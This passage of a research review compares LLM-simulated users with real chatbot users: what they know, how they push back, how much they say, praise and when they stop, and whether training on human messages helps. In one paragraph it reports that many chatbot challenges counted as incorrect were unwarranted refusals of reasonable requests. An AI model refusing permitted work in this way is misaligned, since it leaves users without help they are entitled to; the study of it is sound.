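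The candidates carry information about the answer, since deleting them from a query damaged its search results more than deleting the same number of other words. But they explained less than 2% of the variation in retrieval scores, so although the intrusion rate helps in finding unrealistic queries, it is nearly useless for predicting how much a set of generated queries will distort a test of search systems.

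The models also showed the curse of knowledge when they judged what people know. Six models did the same classification as the human judges, and they labelled as common knowledge 16–32% of the concepts that people thought needed research. The models agreed with one another far more than with people. If a developer asks a second model whether a simulated question contains specialist knowledge, that model may therefore wrongly answer no because it makes the same mistake as the first.

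### Filtering works on what the filter can see

No prompt removed the candidates, so Ma and colleagues tried discarding queries afterwards. For each topic, they pooled several hundred queries from the three backstory-only prompts and selected those with the fewest candidates. For 99 of the 100 topics, the selected queries contained no candidates, and a pool of five queries was enough for 95. For the remaining topic, they removed the candidates by generating new queries with an explicit list of concepts to avoid.

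The 99% elimination figure is less impressive than it sounds because the same software selected and scored the queries. The result shows that models often write queries without detectable answer-side concepts, so it is easy to generate several and keep one that has none. The method also needs a good supply of human queries and relevant documents for every topic, and a developer who has those may not need simulated queries except to increase the total number. Selection also changes the mix of queries, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that the selected ones are representative of what people type.

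A filter of this kind also can't detect when a model's knowledge influences which question it asks, if the question contains no telltale word. Suppose one in a hundred people wondering why their bread didn't rise asks whether they used too much salt. A model that knows salt was the cause might ask about it every time, and the filter would pass all of those questions because a human had used the word "salt".

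Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, found evidence that a model's knowledge can influence its ratings even when it plays someone who lacks that knowledge. They told models to play people who knew little about subjects such as food additives and dietary supplements and had never heard of a particular item. For comparison, they invented a similar-looking name for each real item, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. When asked, the simulated people denied knowing the real items all 192 times. Yet in a separate experiment with five models, the simulated people rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than the invented ones.

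The effect is small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between simulated experts' scores for good and bad items. Part of the effect could come from the names, since a real name may sound more trustworthy. The study also had no comparison group of real people who lacked the knowledge. But the result shows that a simulated user's claim not to know something is poor evidence that the knowledge isn't affecting its behaviour.

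### Models playing schoolchildren

In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) compared simulated ignorance with real ignorance, using a reading test in which 2,359 Norwegian primary-school pupils gave 71,789 answers to 750 questions about short texts. They told six models to answer as a typical pupil of 10 or 11 would, and added that the pupil might not always be right.

The half of the pupils whom the researchers used as their main comparison scored 68.7% on average, while the models scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. The models' scores also varied so little between simulated pupils that random guessing, which scored 37.8%, came closer to the children's spread. Stronger models were less realistic. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%, compared with 95.8% for the smaller, older GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5%, compared with 97.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

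Balog and Bakken then limited what the model could use. The model first read the text and wrote down at most four facts from it. The researchers then removed the text, and the model had to answer from its list. They took the limit of four from research on adult working memory, which holds about four items, rather than adjusting it until the scores matched.

This brought the average much closer to the pupils'. The gap shrank from 28.5 to 3.1 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 28.7 to 12.9 for GPT-5.4. A second version let the model see the question before choosing at most two facts. It closed much less of the gap, presumably because a capable model usually picks the two facts it needs.

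A model can match children's average score without finding the same questions difficult. Balog and Bakken correlated the difficulty of each question for pupils with its difficulty for the simulated ones. The correlation between two halves of the real pupils was 0.90. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 0.30 with the four-fact limit and 0.29 without it. The two-fact version reached 0.45, but random guessing reached 0.41 because some formats, such as true-or-false questions, are easier to guess correctly. Keeping a random selection of facts also worked about as well as letting the model choose the important ones. The limit therefore brings models' scores closer to children's mainly by depriving them of information, with little sign that it makes them read as children do.

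This experiment tested answers, so it is only indirect evidence about questions. A simulated pupil who has understood everything has no confusion to ask about, but a model that answers too well might still be able to write a child's question. The remedy also works only for knowledge the model gets from its input. In this experiment, everything a pupil needed was in a text that the researchers could take away. Ma and colleagues' backstory-only prompts included no such text, and the medical vocabulary came from training, so hiding part of the backstory would not remove it. Limiting the input should help more when a simulator has been shown too much, for example a user intent written from a whole conversation, including the answers.

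### Does a stronger model hide its knowledge better?

Balog and Bakken's finding that stronger models are worse at simulating children doesn't hold everywhere. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied simulated pupils that teachers practise on. Each pupil has a written profile of what it knows and which misconceptions it should keep. The researchers took 130 conversations in which people had already spotted a departure from the profile. In the two subjects where GPT-5.3 played the pupil, more than half of the departures involved knowledge or methods the pupil should not have had.

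They then replayed such moments with five configurations of OpenAI models. The more capable ones generally gave away less. The difference may arise because a detailed profile gives a strong model something definite to follow, while "act like a 5th-grader" leaves it to guess what a child can't do. However, the comparison is biased against GPT-5.3, because all the moments came from conversations in which that model had already failed. This selection also makes leakage look more frequent than it is.

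Seeing the earlier conversation made the problem worse. In a subtraction exercise, GPT-5.3 again showed too much knowledge in 61.7% of cases when it received only the teacher's last question, and in 70–90% when it also received the earlier conversation. More reasoning did not consistently help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 showed too much knowledge slightly less often when it saw a single question, but slightly more often when it saw a conversation.

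Small models can fail to act ignorant even when explicitly told to. In *The Imperfect Learner* (2025), a simulated teacher probed a simulated pupil, sometimes with trick questions, about a concept that the instructions marked as unknown. The small open model Qwen3-8B, playing the pupil, revealed the concept about half the time.

### Keeping a record of ignorance, or removing the knowledge

A fixed profile also fails to reflect how real askers learn from the answers. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that updates its profile during the conversation. It breaks a topic into concepts, records which ones depend on others, and tracks whether the simulated user is unaware of each concept, struggling with it, partly familiar with it or sure of it. The user is not allowed to mention concepts it is unaware of, and it asks vaguer questions where it understands little.

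The model that writes the simulated user's messages also judges, in a separate step, how well each assistant reply explained each concept. Fixed rules then determine what the user has learned. Mentioning a concept makes the user aware of it, but the user progresses further only if the reply explains it properly. The user can't master a concept before its prerequisites, and a reply that introduces too much at once teaches less. An answer therefore changes which questions the user is allowed to ask next, as the working test of an information-seeking question requires.

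The researchers compared the simulator with 705 sessions in which real people worked with assistants. Where people clearly preferred one of two assistants, the simulator agreed with them in 73–74% of comparisons. On the one score that simpler simulators could also produce, it agreed 77% of the time and the best simpler simulator agreed 73% of the time, a difference of one comparison out of 22. These results are about ranking assistants, so they are only indirect evidence that the questions are realistic. The method still depends on the model following instructions, because the prompt lists the concepts that the user doesn't know and the model has to avoid them.

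Another approach tries to remove the knowledge from the model itself. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, trained a small open model to lose some of its knowledge of Python. The original model answered about 85% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% when the researchers targeted a tenth of the questions on the chosen topics, and below 50% when they targeted 40% or more. Teaching the model again restored part of what it had lost.

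This comes closer to real ignorance than asking the model to pretend, but the method trained the model towards plausible wrong answers. The model may therefore behave like someone with firm misconceptions, while a curious beginner often knows that something is missing. To produce a beginner's question, the method would have to remove the answer but leave enough understanding to notice the gap. Multiple-choice scores can't show whether it does that.

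### Holding a position or checking the facts

Knowledge can also affect how a simulated user responds to an answer. In Huang's study of WildChat conversations, real users pushed back about 12 percentage points more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, while one GPT-based simulator pushed back equally often after both. That simulator, GPT-6 Luna, was not insensitive to the replies. It was responding to something else. Huang had another model judge whether the position the chatbot took was correct, and split the results accordingly:

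| Chatbot's reply | Chatbot's position | Real users who pushed back | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges the user | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenges the user | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorses the user's view | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorses the user's view | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users pushed back about 12 percentage points more often when the chatbot challenged them, whether or not it was right, and only about 5 points more often when it made an error. For GPT-6 Luna, an error raised the rate of pushback by 28 points when the chatbot challenged the user and by 42 when it agreed. GPT-6 Luna pushed back most when the chatbot agreed with a mistaken user, so it was disputing the view it was supposed to hold.

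In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because to an outside observer the fall takes forever and the hole evaporates first. The chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees an object cross the horizon. The real user then repeated the argument. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same user, objected that the argument fails because the infinite time comes from the choice of coordinates. In 20 conversations where the chatbot had endorsed a mistake, GPT-6 Luna corrected the user's claim ten times, and no real user did.

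Other simulators came closer to people in their reactions to being challenged. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed back after 33.8% of challenges and 25.6% of endorsements, a difference of 8 points, compared with 12 for real users in the same conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rates were 50.0% and 33.0%, so it reacted to a challenge at least as strongly as people but pushed back far too often overall. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates were 13.5% and 7.1%, but Huang tested the Claude models on only 200 conversations, too few to distinguish Haiku from either people or GPT-6 Luna. Sol, Sonnet and Claude Opus 5.5 also pushed back more when the chatbot was wrong, so fact-checking apparently doesn't by itself prevent a simulator from reacting to disagreement as people do.

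### Is knowledge the whole explanation?

Huang tried two ways of correcting GPT-6 Luna. The first was to give the model real users' replies from three similar conversations in which the chatbot had taken the same stance. This brought the overall amount of pushback closer to people's, but the simulator still pushed back almost as often after endorsements (23.5%) as after challenges (24.0%). Examples chosen at random did no worse. The model seems to have learned from the examples how people talk, but not when they object.

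The second told the simulator to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Pushback now rose by 12 points after a challenge, close to the 10 points for real users in that sample. But almost all of the change came from conversations in which the chatbot endorsed a mistake, where pushback fell from 56.6% to 41.3%. When the chatbot wrongly challenged the user, pushback fell only slightly, from 53.7% to 52.0%.

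If the simulator's extra knowledge were the only problem, and the instruction had limited that knowledge, both figures should have fallen. Perhaps the instruction didn't limit it, and the simulator only followed its directions, including the one to react to agreement. The simulator also ended the conversation more often, in 13.1% of cases instead of 3.5%. Huang's experiment changed both parts of the instruction together, so it can't show which one mattered.

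Some of the apparent fact-checking may not need expert knowledge. Many of the challenges that the judge marked as incorrect were unwarranted objections or refusals, and a user doesn't have to know physics to see that a chatbot has refused a reasonable request. The judge also came from the same model family as GPT-6 Luna, so "incorrect" partly means incorrect by that model family's standards. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged a smaller set of challenges instead, real users still pushed back more when the chatbot was wrong (26.6%, up from 13.8%), though the increase was larger for the simulator (49.5%, up from 25.4%).

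Part of the original difference depends on what counts as pushback. After a challenge, 21.2% of the simulator's messages claimed that the chatbot had misunderstood ("I meant…"), compared with 5.7% of real users' messages. Huang's scheme counts these claims separately from pushback, but in a sample of 40, about half made the same demand in different words. Counting that half as pushback reduces the simulator's shortfall from 12 points to about 5.

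A habit of correcting mistakes could produce much of the same behaviour. Developers train assistant models to be accurate, so a model might correctly identify what the user believes and still correct it when writing it down. An instruction could partly change that habit, as the drop from 56.6% to 41.3% suggests. The effect on simulated questions is much the same under either explanation. Someone who believes that nothing falls into a black hole may ask where all the matter piles up, but a simulator that corrects the belief first will never ask that question.

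## How do simulated users behave over a whole conversation?

A simulator that writes a believable first question can still behave unlike a person later in the conversation. A person also decides how much to say at the start, how to react to each reply, what to ask next and when to stop.

Simulated users also thank the chatbot far more often than people do and usually make fewer grammatical mistakes. As with single questions, these differences in wording matter less than differences in what users are trying to find out.

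### How much people say at the start

People often leave part of a request out of their first message. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) divided 2,000 requests from WildChat into parts. A request for a birthday poem, for example, might have three parts: who it is for, how long it should be and a mention of the family dog. In conversations of up to six turns, real users' first messages covered 56% of the parts on average. When GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro played the users, their first messages covered 70–77%.

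Role-played simulators also took more words to say the same things. People typically used 34 words for each part of a request, while the six assistant models in the study used between 77 and 190. Having said so much at the start, the simulators then repeated themselves. A third of real users' messages only repeated earlier information, compared with 36–57% of the simulators' messages. (Naous and colleagues had found that older GPT-based simulators tended to mention each part just once.)

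A person may leave something out because typing takes effort, or because they haven't thought of it yet. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark built on 909 conversations about mathematics and document writing, notes that many instructions emerge only as a conversation goes on. Suppose someone planning a weekend away asks which museums to visit, learns that the best one closes on Sundays, and then asks for a plan that starts on Friday. A simulator working from a summary of the conversation might mention Friday in its first message, which would be answer-side knowledge.

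Gul and colleagues gave the simulators a vaguer summary than the list they used for scoring, but both came from the finished conversation. So we can't tell from their figures how much of the remaining 44% people were holding back and how much hadn't occurred to them yet.

Developers can also force a simulator to reveal its request slowly. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes a test in which the simulated user has hidden details and reveals one only when the assistant's question matches it. Every assistant faces the same rule, so the test is a fair way to compare how well they ask questions. It is less realistic as a model of users, who may volunteer a missing detail, such as their budget, when they see a draft without it.

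### The same tasks for people and simulators

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares people with GPT-based simulators in an experiment using the same four kinds of task: planning a trip, planning a meal, choosing a gift and planning how to learn a skill. Conversations in chat logs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the simulator. The 146 participants produced 2,124 conversations, and simulators with 85 invented profiles produced 1,856. GPT-4o classified most aspects of the conversations, and its labels matched manual checks of a sample at least 89% of the time.

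| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Length of the user's messages (tokens per turn) | 37 | 178 |
| Conversations with specific questions | 69.8% | 53.6% |
| Conversations with questions that depend heavily on earlier context | 44.9% | 16.4% |
| Conversations that start broadly, then go into detail | 94.5% | 84.1% |
| Conversations in which the user promises to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
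| Conversations with a polite tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |

People more often asked for one thing at a time and adjusted the next request to the reply, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once. But simulated users mostly went step by step when choosing gifts, and people mostly asked for a complete plan when learning a skill. Beginners may need to start with a plan because they don't yet know enough about the subject to divide it into steps.

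People and simulators worked under slightly different conditions. People talked to models from several companies, while simulators talked only to GPT models, although people behaved similarly with GPT and other models. People also had 79 tasks, while simulators had 22. Because the researchers assigned the tasks, some participants may have asked about a skill they did not want to learn.

### What people leave out about themselves

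Simulated users also reveal more about themselves than real users do. Liu and colleagues' framework, realsim, compares conversations on eight dimensions: length, intent, feedback, emotion, personal details, apparent knowledge, errors, and the readability and vocabulary of the messages. They took about 1,000 real conversations in 16 domains, from nutrition to song writing, and summarised the task in each. Seven simulators then carried out the same tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant.

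GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 role-played six of the seven simulated users. Each model played a generic human user and a person invented to suit the task, such as an adult just diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The seventh was the trained simulator from Naous and colleagues.

Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The role-played simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102, and often used the extra words to mention family or colleagues, things they had done and future plans. These details make the chatbot's task easier. For example, a simulated user who wants help with a diet may already have listed their allergies, which the chatbot might have to ask a real person about.

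### What people ask next

One way to judge a follow-up question is to compare it with what the real person wrote next. Ivey and colleagues (first released 2024, published 2026) did this for 2,000 English conversations from WildChat. They used nine open models, now mainly of historical interest, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large. They wrote 50 prompts, 46 of which produced usable output, for a total of 828,000 simulated replies.

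The researchers compared simulated and real replies on 21 measures. One was whether the user wrote anything, and the others covered vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and style. For most measures, they calculated the correlation between the simulated and real replies. A correlation of 1 would mean that simulated messages were longer, politer or more negative in exactly the conversations where real ones were, and 0 would mean there was no relation. With the best prompts, Llama 3.1 70B's average correlations ranged from 0.10 for sentence structure to 0.17 for meaning.

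The models' scores are very low, but people scored poorly too. Twelve of the researchers read the same openings and predicted what the user would write. They did better than the models on sentence structure but no better on vocabulary, meaning or style. According to the published version, two people in the same position may act differently. In one conversation, the chatbot had explained how to calculate the probability that ten randomly chosen adults all have high blood pressure. The user might reasonably have asked about one step, posed a related problem or stopped replying. One simulator instead wrote of feeling "a sense of wonder at the intricacies of the human experience", which hardly anyone would write.

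Predicting what one person will do is different from matching a population's behavior. Suppose that after a certain reply, half of users stop, a quarter ask for clarification and a quarter ask something new. A simulator that picks at random in these proportions matches the population perfectly, but it predicts a given user's choice only 37.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²). A simulator that always stops is right 50% of the time but would be useless for testing a chatbot. Low accuracy at predicting individuals is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is unrealistic, unless people can do the same task much better.

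*Sim4IA-Bench* (Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues, 2025) allows for some of this variety. Its simulators make ten guesses at the last query in a real person's academic search session. One of the scores rewards guesses that are close in meaning to the real query, especially near the top of the list, and penalises lists of near-duplicates. A sensible guess can still score nothing, because each session has only one real last query.

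Liu and colleagues compared real and simulated users as whole populations and found that they wanted different things. Real users mostly looked up information or had the chatbot write something, while simulated users more often asked for analysis or how-to guidance. In job applications, for example, real people had the chatbot write or edit a résumé, but GPT-4o mini, playing the user, asked how to improve one. By this measure, simulated users seem keener to learn than real people, so a test that relied on them would measure the chatbot's teaching more than its writing.

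Simulated users ask too many questions in some settings and too few in others. In customer-service tests, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found questions in 18.8% of simulated users' turns and 9.8% of real users'. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) studied virtual worlds where an assistant talks with someone carrying out a task, and found that people asked questions or corrected the assistant more often than simulated users did. Simulated users more often announced what they were about to do, in 23.8% of their remarks compared with 1.3% of human ones. The human sample was only 154 remarks, but this gap is too large to be due to chance.

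Whether a question builds on the previous answer is a better measure of inquiry than the number of questions asked. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people's questions were nearly three times as likely as generated ones to depend heavily on the earlier conversation. Some simulators weaken this connection by asking several follow-up questions in one message. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) instructs the model that judges simulators to penalise this as typical simulator behaviour.

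People's questions were also more specific, except when they were planning to learn a skill. In those conversations, 83.3% of simulated users asked specific questions, compared with 62.7% of people. Wang and colleagues suggest that people struggled to be specific about skills they didn't have. The simulators' greater specificity in these conversations fits the curse of knowledge.

Simulated users also lack some knowledge that real users have. Liu and colleagues used a model to list what each user seemed to know and not know, then compared the lists by meaning. Real and simulated users' apparent knowledge was most similar when they were naming brands or applying for jobs, and least similar when they were discussing health or politics. In the health conversations, the real users' apparent knowledge was richer and more specific. A model may have more medical knowledge than most patients, but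 a one-line summary doesn't include details such as when the pain started or which tablets failed to help.

People and simulated users mostly explored plans in the same order, usually starting with an overview and then examining particular parts. The exception was gifts, where 55% of simulated users surveyed the options without going into detail about any of them, compared with 6% of people. Wang and colleagues also report that GPT-4o rated nearly all the advice in both sets of conversations as highly useful. These ratings mostly reflect the assistants' ability, so they are weak evidence that the simulated users behaved like people.

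### How people react to an answer

People usually don't comment on a chatbot's answer before moving on. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 71.66% of people gave no feedback during the conversation, 25.05% gave only positive feedback, 1.98% gave only negative feedback and 1.32% gave both. Among simulated users, 99.62% gave only positive feedback, 0.32% gave no feedback, 0.05% gave both kinds and 0% gave only negative feedback.

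Total variation distance, the measure that Liu and colleagues use for such comparisons, reduces the difference between two sets of shares to one number. It is half the sum of the differences in each category:

½ × (71.34 + 74.57 + 1.98 + 1.27) = 74.6 percentage points

Halving the sum avoids counting each change twice, since a conversation that leaves one category must enter another. About 75 of every 100 simulated conversations would have to change category to match the shares in people's conversations. The distance would be 0 if the shares were identical and 100 if the two sets of conversations had no categories in common.

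These are the distances from real users that Liu and colleagues found for the six role-played simulators:

| Simulator | Words per conversation | Intents | Feedback | Personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, generic user | 418 | 28.3 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, invented person | 524 | 29.6 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic user | 659 | 14.7 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, invented person | 2,102 | 14.9 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
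| Gemma 3, generic user | 309 | 23.8 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, invented person | 412 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

The feedback distances are not comparable with the 74.6 above, because Liu and colleagues labelled each message instead of each conversation and used more categories. Small differences in intent also mean little, since on average about a quarter of the labelling model's intent labels were wrong when checked against human labels. But inventing a person clearly raised the distance for personal details, by 28 to 34 points, while hardly changing what the simulators asked for or how they reacted.

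The simulators' feedback was mostly praise. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real people with simulated versions of them and found the same tendency. On a ten-point scale of how much users agreed with and validated the assistant, real people averaged 1.18 and simulated users averaged 3.41.

When simulated users praise nearly every conversation, their ratings can't be used to tell good answers from bad ones. Wang and colleagues' simulators gave the top mark for practicality to 99.7% of their own conversations, but outside readers gave it to only 82.8% of them. In the meal-planning task, the outside readers judged that just over half of the simulated conversations had produced only one option, where a person might have asked what else they could cook.

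Reactions matter most when the person is losing interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* uses 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. These customers would be spending their own money, so unlike participants with an assigned task, they could decide they didn't want the service. Chen gave a simulator the customer's profile and the real conversation up to a certain point, and had it write the customer's next message. Another model then judged how close the real and simulated customers seemed to buying.

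The simulator was nearly right about customers who went on to buy. Among those who didn't, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages seemed to weigh up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. Real customers said they were busy, or "not now", and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price. The simulator therefore generated questions that look like curiosity where real customers had lost interest.

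Chen then told the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or unresponsive. This brought its average much closer to real customers', but mainly by making eventual buyers too reluctant. The gap between its errors for buyers and non-buyers barely shrank, so the simulator was expressing a lack of interest without matching it to the customers who lacked interest. Huang's simulators had a similar problem with disagreement, often disagreeing when the chatbot had just agreed with them.

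### When people stop asking

In the 2,000 conversations that Ivey and colleagues used, 761 people (38%) continued after the chatbot's first reply and 1,239 stopped. The simulators continued 87.1% to 98.6% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers scored predictions of these endings with F1, which combines two proportions. Precision, P, is the share of predicted endings that were real, and recall, R, is the share of real endings that the simulator predicted:

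F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Deciding by coin toss whether to end each conversation gives an F1 of 0.55, with a precision of 0.62, because 62% of people stopped, and a recall of 0.5. The human predictors had an F1 of 0.60, and the nine models had F1 scores between 0.02 and 0.21.

F1 makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, because predictors that end conversations often get higher scores. A simulator that ended every conversation would score 0.77, higher than the human predictors. The more serious problem is that the simulators were about equally likely to stop whether or not the real person had. The human predictors stopped more often when the real person did, so they could at least partly tell when a conversation was over.

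The published version adds several results. GPT-5 mini scored 0.15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.20, no real improvement on the older models. Base models tended to score higher than assistant models from the same families, such as 0.23 against 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the margins of error are wide. Showing the simulators up to ten earlier messages did not help, and prompts that mentioned the possibility of not replying still averaged only 0.11. Ivey and colleagues also revised their conclusion about language. In the 2024 version they concluded that models struggle in Chinese and Russian, but they now conclude that performance in those languages is roughly the same as in English.

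More recent models vary widely in how often they end a conversation. When Gul and colleagues gave them a request and let them decide when to finish, DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 22% of its conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol 50% and Kimi K2.6 64%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B ended 91%. These figures measure only whether the simulator ended the conversation, so Qwen may have stopped at the wrong moments.

Other simulators stop too soon. Wang and colleagues asked their simulators after every reply whether to end the conversation, and the simulators took fewer turns than people in all four kinds of task. In Liu and colleagues' study, real conversations averaged 7.0 turns, while Gemma 3 as a generic user averaged 4.3 and GPT-5.2 averaged 5.0. Liu and colleagues did not let any simulator stop before the fourth turn or continue past the tenth. Without the lower limit, the simulators that stopped early might have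 taken even fewer turns.

GPT-5.2 playing an invented person averaged 7.01 turns per conversation, exactly the same as real people. But across the 16 domains, the lengths of its conversations had a correlation of −0.28 with the lengths of people's, so if anything it tended to talk longer where people were briefer. For the other role-played simulators, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.33. Their choices of intent in each domain were much closer to people's, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.88.

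Some simulators hardly ever stop and others stop early, possibly because they were given different information. Ivey and colleagues' simulators saw only an opening message and a reply, with no description of what the user wanted, so they had little basis for deciding that the user was satisfied. Simulators with a task description can stop as soon as the chatbot has covered everything in it. People also stop because they have lost patience, found the answer elsewhere or been interrupted. Chat logs don't show why a user stopped, so developers can't tell from them which endings a simulator should learn from.

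## Does training on human messages produce better simulated users?

Most of the simulators described so far are assistant models told to act as users. Many of their faults, such as completeness, politeness and a tendency to prolong conversations, would be virtues in an assistant. If assistant training causes these faults, a model trained on users' own messages should have fewer of them.

### Why assistant training could get in the way

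*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* gives a reason to expect this. A base model learns from text by a huge number of people, and the start of a conversation holds clues about what sort of person is writing. If c is the conversation so far, u is a possible next message and z is a kind of speaker, then

P(u | c) = sum over all z of P(z | c) × P(u | c, z)

Suppose the conversation suggests a 60% chance that the speaker is a student and a 40% chance that they are a programmer. A student would ask "why?" 30% of the time and a programmer 5%. The model should then write "why?" in 20% of its attempts (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05). The researchers call this a persona mixture model. Assistant training gives the model one consistent voice, which removes most of the mixture.

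*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also argues that post-training narrows a model's output, because its examples are polished, structured replies that raters prefer. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about models used in place of people in social science.

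One way to test the explanation is to measure how surprising a model finds people's messages before and after assistant training. The usual measure is perplexity. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log P(token 1) + … + log P(token N)) ÷ N)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a message, its perplexity is 4, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity on people's messages means the model predicts them better.

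The persona-mixture researchers compared base models with assistant versions of the same models. On Reddit comments, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B had a perplexity of 12.9 for people's text and 16.5 for its own. The assistant version had 32.2 for people's text and only 2.8 for its own, so training had made the model's own text much easier for it to predict and people's text much harder. Perplexity for people's comments rose in all six pairs with published results. The effect was smaller on WildChat, where Qwen2.5-14B's perplexity for users' messages rose from 3.8 to 5.9.

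### Reversing the roles

To turn base models into their simulators, called UserLM, Naous and colleagues split each WildChat conversation into several training examples. Suppose someone asks why their bread did not rise, reads the answer, asks about salt, reads that answer and leaves. The conversation has two user messages and gives three training examples:

1. Given the user intent, write the first question.
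2. Given the intent, the first question and the reply, write the question about salt.
3. Given the intent and the whole conversation, write a special token that ends it.

A conversation with K user messages therefore gives K + 1 examples. The 343,951 training conversations produced 1,047,930 examples. Each conversation has one opening and one ending, so about 360,000 examples, roughly a third, show how a person follows up an answer. The researchers put all of a person's conversations in the same split, so the test set contained only people the model had not trained on.

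With the intent supplied, the larger simulator, UserLM-8b, had a perplexity of 4.33 on the unseen WildChat users and 7.42 on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations. The assistant version of Llama 3 8B, the model it was built from, had 21.40 and 36.29. The training clearly worked, but the size of the gap depends on the set-up. In this experiment the untrained base model did even worse than the assistant version (48.13 on WildChat), whereas in the persona-mixture study the base model did better. A closely related base model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a perplexity of 4.33 in that study without any training on users. The two studies may have formatted the conversations differently, and the persona-mixture study left out opening messages, where Naous and colleagues found the largest differences. Part of what UserLM learned may therefore have been how to start a conversation.

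Naous and colleagues also trained simulators from the assistant versions of the two models. The larger assistant produced a worse simulator than the smaller assistant did, with a perplexity of 27.25 against 18.45, whereas the larger base model produced a better simulator than the smaller base model. A detector of AI-written text rated the 8B simulator 57% human on average when it started from the assistant and 80% when it started from the base model. These results fit the explanation well, but they don't show that a simulator must start from a base model, since several later simulators described below started from assistants and came close to people's style.

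### Six tests of behaviour

Naous and colleagues then compared UserLM with assistants told to play users. In the table, higher scores are better except for shared words, where lower is better. A dash means the researchers had no human figure.

| Test | People | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages (%) | 94.0 | 94.6 | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Words shared with the intent (%) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
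| Ending where the real person did (F1, %) | – | 63.5 | 15.3 | 1.4 |
| Human according to the detector (%) | 90.2 | 80.2 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Not answering its own question (%) | – | 94.0 | 80.2 | 38.9 |
| Keeping to its request (%) | – | 94.7 | 88.7 | 71.0 |

The fifth test comes closest to testing whether the simulated user sincerely wants an answer. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, then answered its own question 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b. A person who wanted to know could hardly do that except by guessing. The test can't show whether UserLM-8b learned to ask as someone who doesn't know the answer or only learned that users don't answer quiz questions.

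In the sixth test, the chatbot says it can't answer and suggests another subject. For example, when asked who sang a certain song, it might offer to talk about unusual instruments instead. Naous and colleagues count it as a success when the simulator refuses to change the subject. That makes sense for a developer who needs a simulator to stay on task, but a curious person might want to hear about the instruments. Without a comparable figure for humans, we can't tell whether 94.7% is realistic or too high.

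The researchers report that better assistants make worse simulators, but this holds for only some behaviours. GPT-4o was worse than its smaller version at ending conversations, withholding answers and sticking to its request, but better on the other three tests. The larger of two Llama assistants also beat the smaller one on three of the six tests, two of them by a tiny margin. The finding is best read as a warning that greater ability as an assistant doesn't automatically make a model better at simulating users.

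Training can also overcorrect and make simulated conversations too short. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that a simulator trained on WildChat without further guidance averaged 3.55 turns per conversation and 86 words per turn, compared with 4.31 turns and 113 words for people. Prompted simulators mostly continued for 6 to 9 turns. Even so, Liu and colleagues found that UserLM generally behaved more like real users than role-played simulators did.

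### Is a harder user a more realistic one?

Naous and colleagues next had simulated users bring 65 tasks to GPT-4o, ten times each. Some were math word problems and others asked for a short Python program, so a computer could check the results. The assistant succeeded 74.6% of the time when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% of the time when UserLM-8b did. The researchers conclude that assistants have weaknesses that show up with realistic users but not with cooperative simulators.

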